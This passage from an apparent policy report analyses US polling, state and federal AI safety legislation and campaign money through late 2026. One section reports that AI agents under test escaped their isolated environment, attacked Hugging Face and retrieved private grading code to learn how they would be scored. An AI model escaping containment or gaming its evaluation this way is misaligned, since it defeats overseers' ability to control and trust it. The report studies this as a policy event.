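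- Guardrails: the law would require companies to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control".
- Ban: it would be "illegal for the time being" to build AI "more powerful than those currently in existence", until research had proved such systems safe.

The table shows the percentage choosing the first option in each pair, followed by the percentage choosing the second. The last two rows come from separate questions about how to oversee companies.

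| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 |
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 |
| Guardrails or ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65–22 | 70–19 | 62–24 |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62–24 | 67–23 | 61–25 |

At least two-thirds of the support for a ban over no regulation disappeared when voters could choose guardrails instead. Most of the voters who preferred a ban to no regulation apparently wanted the government to do something, and chose the ban when it was the only action offered.

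The institute's "ban" is also much like the Future of Life Institute's "immediate pause", since both would stop development until somebody had shown it to be safe. The pause had 64 per cent support, and the ban had 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation. The polls differ in too many ways for this to be a proper test, but the similar results suggest that the choice between the words "pause" and "ban" matters less than the alternative offered.

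The 66–21 result probably overstates support for guardrails. The question describes guardrails that stop AI from escaping human control, but nobody yet knows how to write a rule that guarantees this. A voter who thinks only a ban would work therefore has to compare it with guardrails that are assumed to work. The wording also favours the ban in some ways, because it stresses that the ban would be temporary and doesn't mention that it might hold back medical advances or give China an advantage.

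Support for restrictions looks far higher when voters don't have to choose. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them". Agreeing with this does not necessarily mean supporting a ban, because the statement does not mention a law and applies to AI more distant than the next model. The agree-or-disagree format probably inflated the figure.

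Voters' opposition to data centres also depended on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute found that 57 per cent would keep new data centres out of their community if the alternative was to allow them with no rules on AI, but only 38 per cent would if the alternative was to allow them with guardrails.

According to the institute's report, export controls divide the parties most, with a gap of 11 points, but its own figures show a larger gap over a ban. Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose a ban over no regulation, but only 5 points more likely to choose guardrails. A legislator who needs votes from both parties therefore has another reason to prefer guardrails.

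The parties also differ over working with other countries, which a lasting ban would probably require. In a May 2026 poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI policy with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently (Fox News, 2026). Republicans were more receptive to a specific plan. When the AI Policy Institute asked about "shared safety standards" and mentioned the objection that China might carry on without restrictions, 49 per cent of Republicans were in favour and 33 per cent against.

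Legislators who consult experts may hear less support for slowing AI development than they would from voters. In an earlier survey, *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI researchers whether to pause, slow, maintain or accelerate AI development. Voters preferred a slower pace than researchers. However, only 1.5 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and they answered long before the events of 2026.

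Pollsters without a policy to promote have also found that Americans are unhappy with how AI is developing. In early 2026, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). That autumn, an AP-NORC poll found that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the same poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Shortly before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. These results make it unlikely that advocacy groups created the discontent through leading questions. But they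 don't show which remedy people want, since someone can oppose a company's plans without wanting to make them a crime.

### Testing and public money

Support for testing depends somewhat on who does it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71 per cent supported and 13 per cent opposed a bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release. For the existing arrangement, in which government experts test models with the companies' cooperation, 59 per cent were in support and 23 per cent were opposed. Support for the government's tests was 16 points lower among Democrats and 7 points lower among Republicans than support for the companies' tests. Democrats may have been reluctant to have the Trump administration do the testing, although the two questions also included different arguments for and against.

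There is much less evidence about public money for safety research. The institute asked 35 questions, none about spending. The closest question was about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models and that a future administration could abolish. Sixty-four per cent wanted Congress to establish it in law and 17 per cent did not. But a law can establish an office without funding it, and respondents were told nothing about the cost.

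Gilens and colleagues found that most Americans prefer preventing disasters to paying for relief, so safety research would probably be popular too. Its popularity could depend on how a pollster describes the price. A programme costing $1 billion a year could also be described as costing about $3 per American, an equivalence frame that makes the same amount sound much cheaper. A useful poll would randomly assign the two descriptions and also ask people to choose between safety research and another use of the money.

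### What officials say

Local US officials became more favourable to AI regulation between 2022 and 2023. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase is about 12 to 24 points. Support rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats.

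Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause. Hatz and colleagues think ChatGPT's release may have driven the change, but they cannot separate its effect from that of the year's other events. Advocates can still be encouraged that many officials changed their minds within a year, especially in the party that usually favors less regulation.

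Across both years, 72 per cent of the officials supported rules to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, and 80 per cent supported stricter data privacy rules, but 58 per cent opposed a universal basic income as a response to AI. None of the fifteen policies they judged was a pause, a ban on more powerful AI or public money for safety research. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so many of these opinions were probably not firm.

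More recent evidence from Congress concerns what staff think voters want. For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staff named the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterms. In April, 93 per cent chose the cost of living and 6 per cent chose AI or data centres. An aide who doesn't expect AI to be among voters' main concerns has little reason to make an AI bill a member's top priority, even if the bill polls well.

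### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

The staff seem to have judged voters correctly. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named it as one of their two most important issues.

People who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority. About 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, but only about 2 per cent both thought it likely and put AI in their top two priorities. That is roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction (2/27), compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else (4/73). Rounding makes these figures approximate, but the gap is clearly small. Persuading voters that AI could kill everyone may therefore create little political pressure.

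It is hard to say how much AI's ranking changed during 2026 because pollsters asked different questions at different times. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) found that 1 per cent of likely voters in closely contested districts named AI as the top priority for Congress. This is lower than the 6 per cent in Jain's survey, partly because voters could name only one issue. By October, 84 per cent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, according to *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. On the eve of the election, an AP-NORC survey still put living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before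 U.S. Midterms* (2026). AI may have become more important to voters after OpenAI's agents escaped in July, but it did not catch up with the economy.

General unease about AI also barely changed between 2023 and June 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life at both points. The largest recent change was the earlier rise from 38 per cent in December 2022. People have become more worried about work, however, and the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026.

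A legislator can lose votes by backing a popular policy if its opponents care about it more than its supporters do. In a hypothetical district that matches the AI Policy Institute's poll, 78 per cent of voters favour guardrails and 8 per cent oppose them. If 1 per cent of the supporters and 10 per cent of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who backs guardrails gains 0.78 per cent of the electorate and loses 0.8 per cent. Donations from the industry could make the loss larger.

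*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) suggests that some AI policies could win votes. It reports a survey experiment on almost 6,200 Americans by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws. The experiment randomly assigned each respondent a Democratic or Republican candidate who supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Respondents then said whether this position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

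Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Republican candidates who wanted to limit state laws lost support in strongly Republican states, though not elsewhere. Toscano and Stone warn that people's predictions about their own votes deserve some scepticism. The respondents also knew only each candidate's party and position on one policy, while a real campaign covers dozens of issues. None of the positions was a pause or a ban, so the experiment cannot show whether a legislator would lose votes by backing one.

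Liability may also suit advocates who disagree about which danger to stress. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted major fines for a company whose AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 per cent wanted them if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant.

Neither party had a large advantage with voters on AI by the midterms. In July, 51 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small advantage in trust on AI. Legislators in either party could therefore make AI their signature issue, but few will lose an election for ignoring it.

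### Whether a radical demand helps a moderate one

Some advocates of modest rules fear that calls for a ban make the whole cause look extreme. Others hope such calls make modest rules look reasonable, which researchers call a positive radical flank effect. The sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg tested this in 2022 in two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about the animal rights movement and the other about the climate movement.

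The researchers gave all participants the same description of a moderate group but varied how radical another group in the same movement was. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants identified more with the moderates and supported them more. The moderates apparently looked less extreme by comparison.

In the experiments, moderate groups benefited when another group used extreme methods, but not when it merely wanted more drastic change. A ban on AI is a radical aim, but most people who demand one use ordinary methods such as petitions, marches and meetings with legislators. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that asking for a ban will help or hurt somebody else's licensing bill.

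Other research on environmental protest has had mixed results. In one pair of experiments, a radical group raised support for moderates in the first study but lowered support for the radicals in the second. In Britain, support for the environmental charity Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent after Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of the charity. Something else could have caused such a small rise, and the same surveys also showed signs of growing polarisation.

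None of this research involved AI protest groups or legislators. The contrast with radicals can help a moderate group only if people can tell the two apart, and a busy congressional aide may think of everyone who warns about AI as one movement. Amodei tried to draw the distinction by rejecting a pause, but Sacks still attacked his plan. Researchers could test the effect by having some people read about a group that wants a permanent ban, then asking all participants about the same licensing bill. They could separately vary whether the group marches or blocks the entrances to AI companies.

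### Asking for a pause, or asking for less

Advocates who ask for a pause or a ban usually do so because they think nothing less would work. If MIRI is right that building smarter-than-human AI would most likely kill everyone, requiring companies to report incidents would leave most of the danger in place. A modest request can also undermine the warning, because a senator who is told that humanity may die, and is then asked only for a reporting requirement, could reasonably doubt that the advocate believes the danger is real. The polls also offer these advocates some support, since most voters prefer a ban to no regulation.

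But legislators rarely have to choose between a ban and no regulation. Any legislator who dislikes a ban can propose a testing bill instead, and voters prefer that kind of alternative to a ban by about three to one. More modest requests can also win over sceptics such as Atkinson. Some of these requests would also make a later pause more practical, because a government cannot stop a training run it doesn't know about and needs good tests to decide when to end a pause.

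Psychologists have found evidence both for making the larger request first and for making the smaller one first. In a 1975 experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, half of the students who had just refused a very large request agreed to a smaller one, compared with 17 per cent of those who heard only the smaller one. This result favours asking for a ban first and then settling for regulation. But in a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, homeowners who had agreed to display a small road safety sign were much more likely to accept a huge one later, which favours starting with regulation. Both experiments involved quick personal favours, so neither is a good guide to how a legislator with months to consult staff, donors and colleagues would respond.

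The two camps disagree most about what happens after a modest law passes. It could be a first step, as the 1977 ozone law was before the Montreal Protocol. Or Congress could consider the problem solved and move on, much as it gave NASA a target for finding asteroids but too little money to meet it. Even the ozone example took more than a decade, which is too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. Someone who expects it to take decades, or who thinks early rules will teach governments how to write better ones, has much more reason to start with a modest law.

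Legislators who think the danger is small and those who think it is large might both vote for a law that names in advance the test result that would trigger a halt. The first group would expect the halt never to happen, and the second would expect it soon. The 82 per cent who want companies to demonstrate control before building smarter-than-human AI were agreeing to a similar condition, although the pollsters did not ask who should decide whether a company had met it.

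## What legislatures did about advanced AI from 2023 to 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law restricting the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois had each approved one, but these laws require much less of companies than the bill California's legislature first passed in 2024. Researchers can establish which requests became law more easily than why they did, because the warnings, incidents and elections were not randomly assigned.

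### California's veto and second attempt

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Under SB 1047, developers who spent over $100 million training a model would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53.

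| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | Optional | Optional |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
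| Duties for companies that rent out computing power | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |

Supporters of SB 1047, including Hinton, Bengio and Musk, argued that voluntary promises were not enough for a technology that might kill many people. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, partly because they thought it would slow innovation. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed, also covers models based on the computing power used to train them, so this objection cannot fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047.

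After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from AI experts, which recommended more transparency. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces what happened to the most disputed provisions. No later state bill in the comparison included the vetoed bill's compulsory shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch". Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it before the final vote. The first version of the RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, but the requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the text Hochul signed. CSIS concluded that the most demanding proposals had failed, while those that resembled existing company practice had become law.

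The two California bills come unusually close to showing how different requests fare with the same warning. They had the same author, went to the same governor, and were both meant to prevent AI from causing mass deaths. The one that required less became law. This is some of the best evidence in the legislative record that what a bill requires affects whether it becomes law, but other things also changed between 2024 and 2025. By 2025, Newsom had the experts' report, Anthropic was campaigning for SB 53, and the new Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

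SB 53, the weaker law, also gives less protection, because it makes companies describe their precautions but gives the state no power to reject inadequate ones. It had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

Some of the lost provisions have since returned. In 2026, Illinois approved SB 315, which requires outside audits. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Newsom signed two more California bills in September of that year. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by January 2028, and AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither requires a kill switch. Advocates of starting with a modest law can cite this sequence in support.

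### What most state bills do

Few state AI bills concern catastrophe. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills and identified 3,124 about AI. They used a language model, with human checks, to sort the bills by what each would do. About 62 per cent would regulate AI, and roughly 13 per cent would promote it. The remaining quarter were purely procedural, creating a task force, study or report but no substantive policy.

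A legislator can sponsor a procedural bill, such as one ordering a study, to look active without doing much, so a count of AI bills exaggerates how much legislators are willing to do. But a study is sometimes the right response to an uncertain warning, and it can lead to a law, as Newsom's expert report did. Observers can tell a serious study from one meant for show by checking whether the legislature acts on the results. Langehennig and Roney classified introduced bills, most of which never become law, so the share of procedural measures among enacted laws could be quite different.

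States also differ in how many AI bills they produce. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 bills to find which combinations of conditions went with high or low activity. Younger states that lean Democratic were active, as were high-income states with Democratic governors. Republican-leaning states were mostly less active, as were older states with low incomes. Denford and colleagues suggest that some states lack the money and staff to regulate AI, while others lack the desire. The study covers only 50 states and cannot show that any one condition caused the difference, but its findings suggest that a persuasive briefing would achieve little in a state with no agency able to enforce a law.

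### Ninety-nine votes to one

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill, one of the most lopsided votes on AI policy in Congress.

Most of the debate before the vote was about issues other than AI safety. Many Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a shorter ban with exceptions for children's safety and for musicians whose voices AI can copy, then decided that the exceptions were too weak. Once the ban was certain to fail, even supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz of Texas voted to remove it, so fewer senators opposed the ban than voted to remove it. Still, a coalition of people worried about children, musicians, states' rights and catastrophe defeated a measure the AI industry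 wanted.

Such a coalition is easier to hold together to block a bill than to pass one, because its members need not agree on what to do instead. President Trump revived the effort with a December 2025 executive order that directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funds. By 2026 the leading bipartisan proposals in both chambers of Congress also contained some limit on state laws.

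Congress has legislated against one present harm with the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Only two House members voted against it. The harm had identifiable victims who could testify, and the law placed little burden on AI developers. This is consistent with the argument for campaigning on present harms, but the bill was also far easier to accept than a licensing scheme, so the vote doesn't establish whether the type of harm or the modest demand mattered more.

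### The Hugging Face break-in and the bills of September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to be isolated. The independent evaluator METR reported the next month that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score the test. OpenAI said five agents also ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code. The incident was sudden and alarming enough to be a possible focusing event, but it left no victims whom the public could easily picture.

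Several of the federal bills that attracted attention afterwards were older than the break-in, and none had become law by early December.

| Sponsors | Main provisions | When it appeared | Last reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | 2025 | Sponsors pressed for a vote in September |
| Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Published safety plans; three-year bar on state laws about AI development | Draft in June 2026 | No majority in sight in September |
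| Cruz (R), Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | Duty to prevent catastrophic harm; power to block unsafe models | Talks reported in September 2026 | Talks stalled by 29 September |
| Kennedy (R) | Kill switch | September 2026 | No vote scheduled |
| Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban on superintelligence; pause; new federal department | September 2026 | Announced on 23 September |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also proposed a kill-switch bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model.

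The Sanders bill goes furthest. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which companies would need approval to release advanced systems. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. A member who wants only the licensing scheme has to oppose the bill or propose another, because it also includes the ban and the pause.

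The legislators' letters and meetings also changed after the break-in. The April roundtable had covered AI risks alongside energy use and investment. In September, Senator Josh Hawley sent Altman 16 questions about the incident and announced a subcommittee investigation, while Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a closed briefing with Hinton and a researcher who had helped investigate the attack. The companies were asking Congress to coordinate a slowdown, but a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on its website asked them to start without waiting for legislation and to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify.

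The most promising federal effort lasted less than three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a plan to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, a requirement similar to the duty in SB 1047. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also have overridden state AI laws. By 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the election. On 29 September, Cruz told the same reporters that the two parties still hadn't agreed on the bill and that any committee vote would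 have to wait until after the election. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported that a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, around the same time.

Some Republican leaders also rejected the warning itself. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted Speaker Johnson as saying that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said the companies could regulate themselves and that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", because China would gain an advantage. Trump called the issue a "hoax". Three days before Johnson rejected a moratorium, Amodei had explicitly said he was not proposing one. But different wording would probably not have won Johnson over, since he opposed compulsory rules of any kind.

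### Why the order of events proves little

The legislators involved in the September bills named causes other than the break-in. People close to the Senate talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI might end in human extinction. Coxon resigned about seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had decided to support the House bill even earlier. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, she wrote that Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model had moved her to do so. Anthropic restricted access to the model in April because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The same announcement led the White House to consider mandatory government review of new models, but it settled for a voluntary scheme in June.

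These accounts are better evidence of cause than the order of events, but politicians may name the cause that sounds best. Trahan's explanation suggests that a convincing demonstration of what a model can do may persuade a legislator even if no one has been harmed.

The congressional calendar could also explain the rush in September. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and Congress usually spends August away from Washington. By the time members returned, OpenAI's lobbyists had urged congressional offices on 9 September to pass safety legislation, and Amodei had published his first essay on 12 September. The break-in may have helped pass the California bills that Newsom signed that month, but it cannot have inspired them, because they had been before the legislature since early 2025.

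Coincidences are also common when there are many events to choose from. If notable warnings and incidents happened at random, once a month on average, about 63 per cent of laws (1 − e⁻¹) would pass within a month after at least one of them, and 86 per cent within two months, even if legislators ignored them all.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers more models and a wider range of harms than any American state law. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, postponed the act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment had been in preparation for months, so its timing is not evidence that the break-in persuaded Europe to delay its rules. The same would have been true of a law that tightened the rules that week, but advocates would have been more inclined to credit the incident.

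A stronger study would look for legislators who changed their position on a bill whose text stayed the same. Researchers could record who had cosponsored the Hawley–Blumenthal bill by 20 July, then compare how many more legislators signed on over the next three months with how many signed on to similar bills on other subjects. This comparison could not separate the effect of the break-in from the effects of Coxon's resignation or Amodei's essay, but it could rule out the possibility that the bill gained cosponsors only because members had returned from their summer break.

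### Money for testing and research

Congress has been more willing to discuss AI testing than to fund it. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended that the government work up to spending $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, most of it unrelated to safety.

CAISI, the federal office that tests frontier models, got far less. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Congress provided $10 million for it in the 2024 budget but cut the total budget of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Biden then asked for roughly $50 million for the agency's AI work, including the institute, but Congress extended existing budgets for 2025 instead. For 2026, Congress allowed CAISI up to $10 million. Britain had started its equivalent in 2023 with £100 million.

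Federal grants for safety research have also been small. In 2023 the National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on making AI systems safe. Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, paid for part of it.

The AI testing budget resembles the asteroid search more than the pandemic money of 2005. No powerful group opposes a modest budget, and sceptics such as Atkinson support one, but no large group of voters or companies loses much when Congress leaves it out. Congress also had no emergency spending bill to attach the money to, as it did after Hurricane Katrina. California has a similar funding gap. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster, which safety researchers could use, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

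Small budgets could weaken even a strong law. If Congress made tests compulsory without paying for more testers, CAISI would have to rely on the companies' own results or make the companies wait for approval. The delays would give opponents a good argument for repeal.

### How AI became partisan

Early AI policy in the states was often bipartisan. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. They also studied debates over laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois had passed. They found broad support in both parties, even for fairly controversial regulation, and identified four things that can turn a new issue partisan:

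- how people define the problem, for example as racial bias or as competition with China;
- which remedy they propose;
- who campaigns for it, since academics tend to be acceptable to both parties and civil rights groups or technology executives may not be;
- which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to, such as policing or insurance.

Advocates could often choose which legislators handled a bill by how they framed it, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". A bill about an algorithm that sets insurance prices can go to legislators who know insurance and already work across party lines. The same legislators might split over a bill they saw as being about race and policing, so framing also affects how legislators see a bill once they have it. Subsystem shopping became harder over time because lobbying grew more coordinated and legislators moved from vague early agreement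 to arguments over binding rules.

Only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited took the survey, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The case studies covered only bills that had passed, so they cannot show how often the same tactics failed.

The federal bills of 2026 seem to continue the subsystem shopping. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives testing to the Energy Department, which already handles nuclear weapons. Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security. Trahan chose the Commerce Department and defended this as a way to keep safety work in public view, outside the national security agencies. All three bills had sponsors from both parties, so Congress had not yet divided cleanly along party lines over AI. Among Republicans, the larger divide was between Trump and members such as Hawley. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was retiring,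 rejected Trump's "hoax" label but still wanted the industry to lead. Members who plan to run again have more reason than Tillis to avoid contradicting the president.

Public concern might counteract party pressure if legislators follow it. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, used about 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 from members of Congress to test whether rises in public attention tended to come before rises in congressional attention. They did for AI in general and for messages about innovation and the economy, but not for messages about ethical and social harms.

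That looks discouraging for anyone who hopes to move Congress through public alarm, but members may not have needed prompting. They were already discussing ethics in 28 per cent of their AI messages, compared with 5 per cent of the public's. Members also posted only about one message on ethics every two or three days, which is little data for detecting an effect. Schiff cautions that his method cannot firmly establish cause. His data end before ChatGPT's release, and none of the three frames he tracked was about extinction.

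### The midterms and campaign money

Opponents and supporters of stricter AI rules both spent heavily on the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It wants light national rules in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

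Democrats won both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, noted that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. The news site Transformer judged in November that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI seemed to decide votes only in some local contests. The success of a group's candidates is poor evidence that its money worked. If a group backs ten candidates who each have a 90 per cent chance of winning, nine will win on average even if the group's money changes no votes. A swing to the Democrats would also have helped any group that had backed more of them.

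Campaign money may have more influence before an election than during it. A state legislator who saw a $100 million group oppose Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and that decision would not appear in any voting record. Anthropic's donation may have reassured some legislators that they would have help, but nobody has measured either effect.

The change of control affects procedure more than opinion. Committee chairs decide which bills get a hearing, and from January the chairs will be Democrats. Representatives Bill Foster of Illinois and Lieu have been pushing for a House select committee on AI with the power to compel witnesses to testify. Jeffries, the Democratic leader, was reportedly open to the idea, but Democrats on committees that already oversee AI may not want to give up their authority. Foster, a former scientist, said that AI was often the top issue when he talked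 to voters at home. Only 6 per cent of voters nationally named it among their top two issues that spring, so either his constituents are unusually concerned about AI or the people who approach a congressman with his background are.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Amodei published his legislative plan four weeks after the election. It would restore much of what California gave up in 2024, including outside testing and a duty that companies could not meet with paperwork alone. In June he had already written that transparency laws were no longer enough and that the government should regulate frontier AI somewhat as it regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical tests.

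Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version of the plan. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving later models, compared with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested for the law. It also delayed training its next model from November to January. Stanton reported that Amodei still wanted a law because a single company breaking ranks could endanger the public even if most of the others were careful. A voluntary wait delays Anthropic while its rivals continue, so the company has an obvious interest in making them wait too.

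Sacks had been arguing against the warnings since September, when he told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe. In October he criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported his warning that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

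A rough calculation supports him on that point. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Reaching 10²⁵ calculations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. The limit in SB 53 is ten times higher, so reaching it would cost about $140 million. Because prices fall over time, a fixed limit covers more companies each year. But Congress could fix this without abandoning the bill by reserving its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as SB 53 does, or by letting an agency raise the limit as chips improve.

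On 1 December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. The next day, VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also called for strict limits. OpenAI's leaders wanted laboratories to prove their safety measures worked before building smarter systems, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). The industry's support is useful because opposition from most of these companies helped defeat SB 1047. It would be more convincing if they still supported a bill after seeing the final text, since companies often endorse regulation in general and then oppose the clauses that would cost them most.

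Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress. Senate Democrats have promised to make AI a top priority. If Trump vetoes their bill, they will need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, and therefore many Republican votes. They could instead attach AI rules or funding for AI testing to a defence or spending bill that he wants to sign, as Congress did with pandemic funding in 2005 and 2006.

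## What advocates report from briefing legislators

Advocates who brief legislators have published detailed accounts of what they asked for, who agreed and what they heard in reply. They were in the room and noticed things a trial might miss, but nobody can tell from their accounts how many of the legislators would have agreed without a briefing. The writers also have reasons to sound successful. In two of the four main accounts they appeal for money, and in a third they recommend that donors give more.

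### From a cold email to a signature

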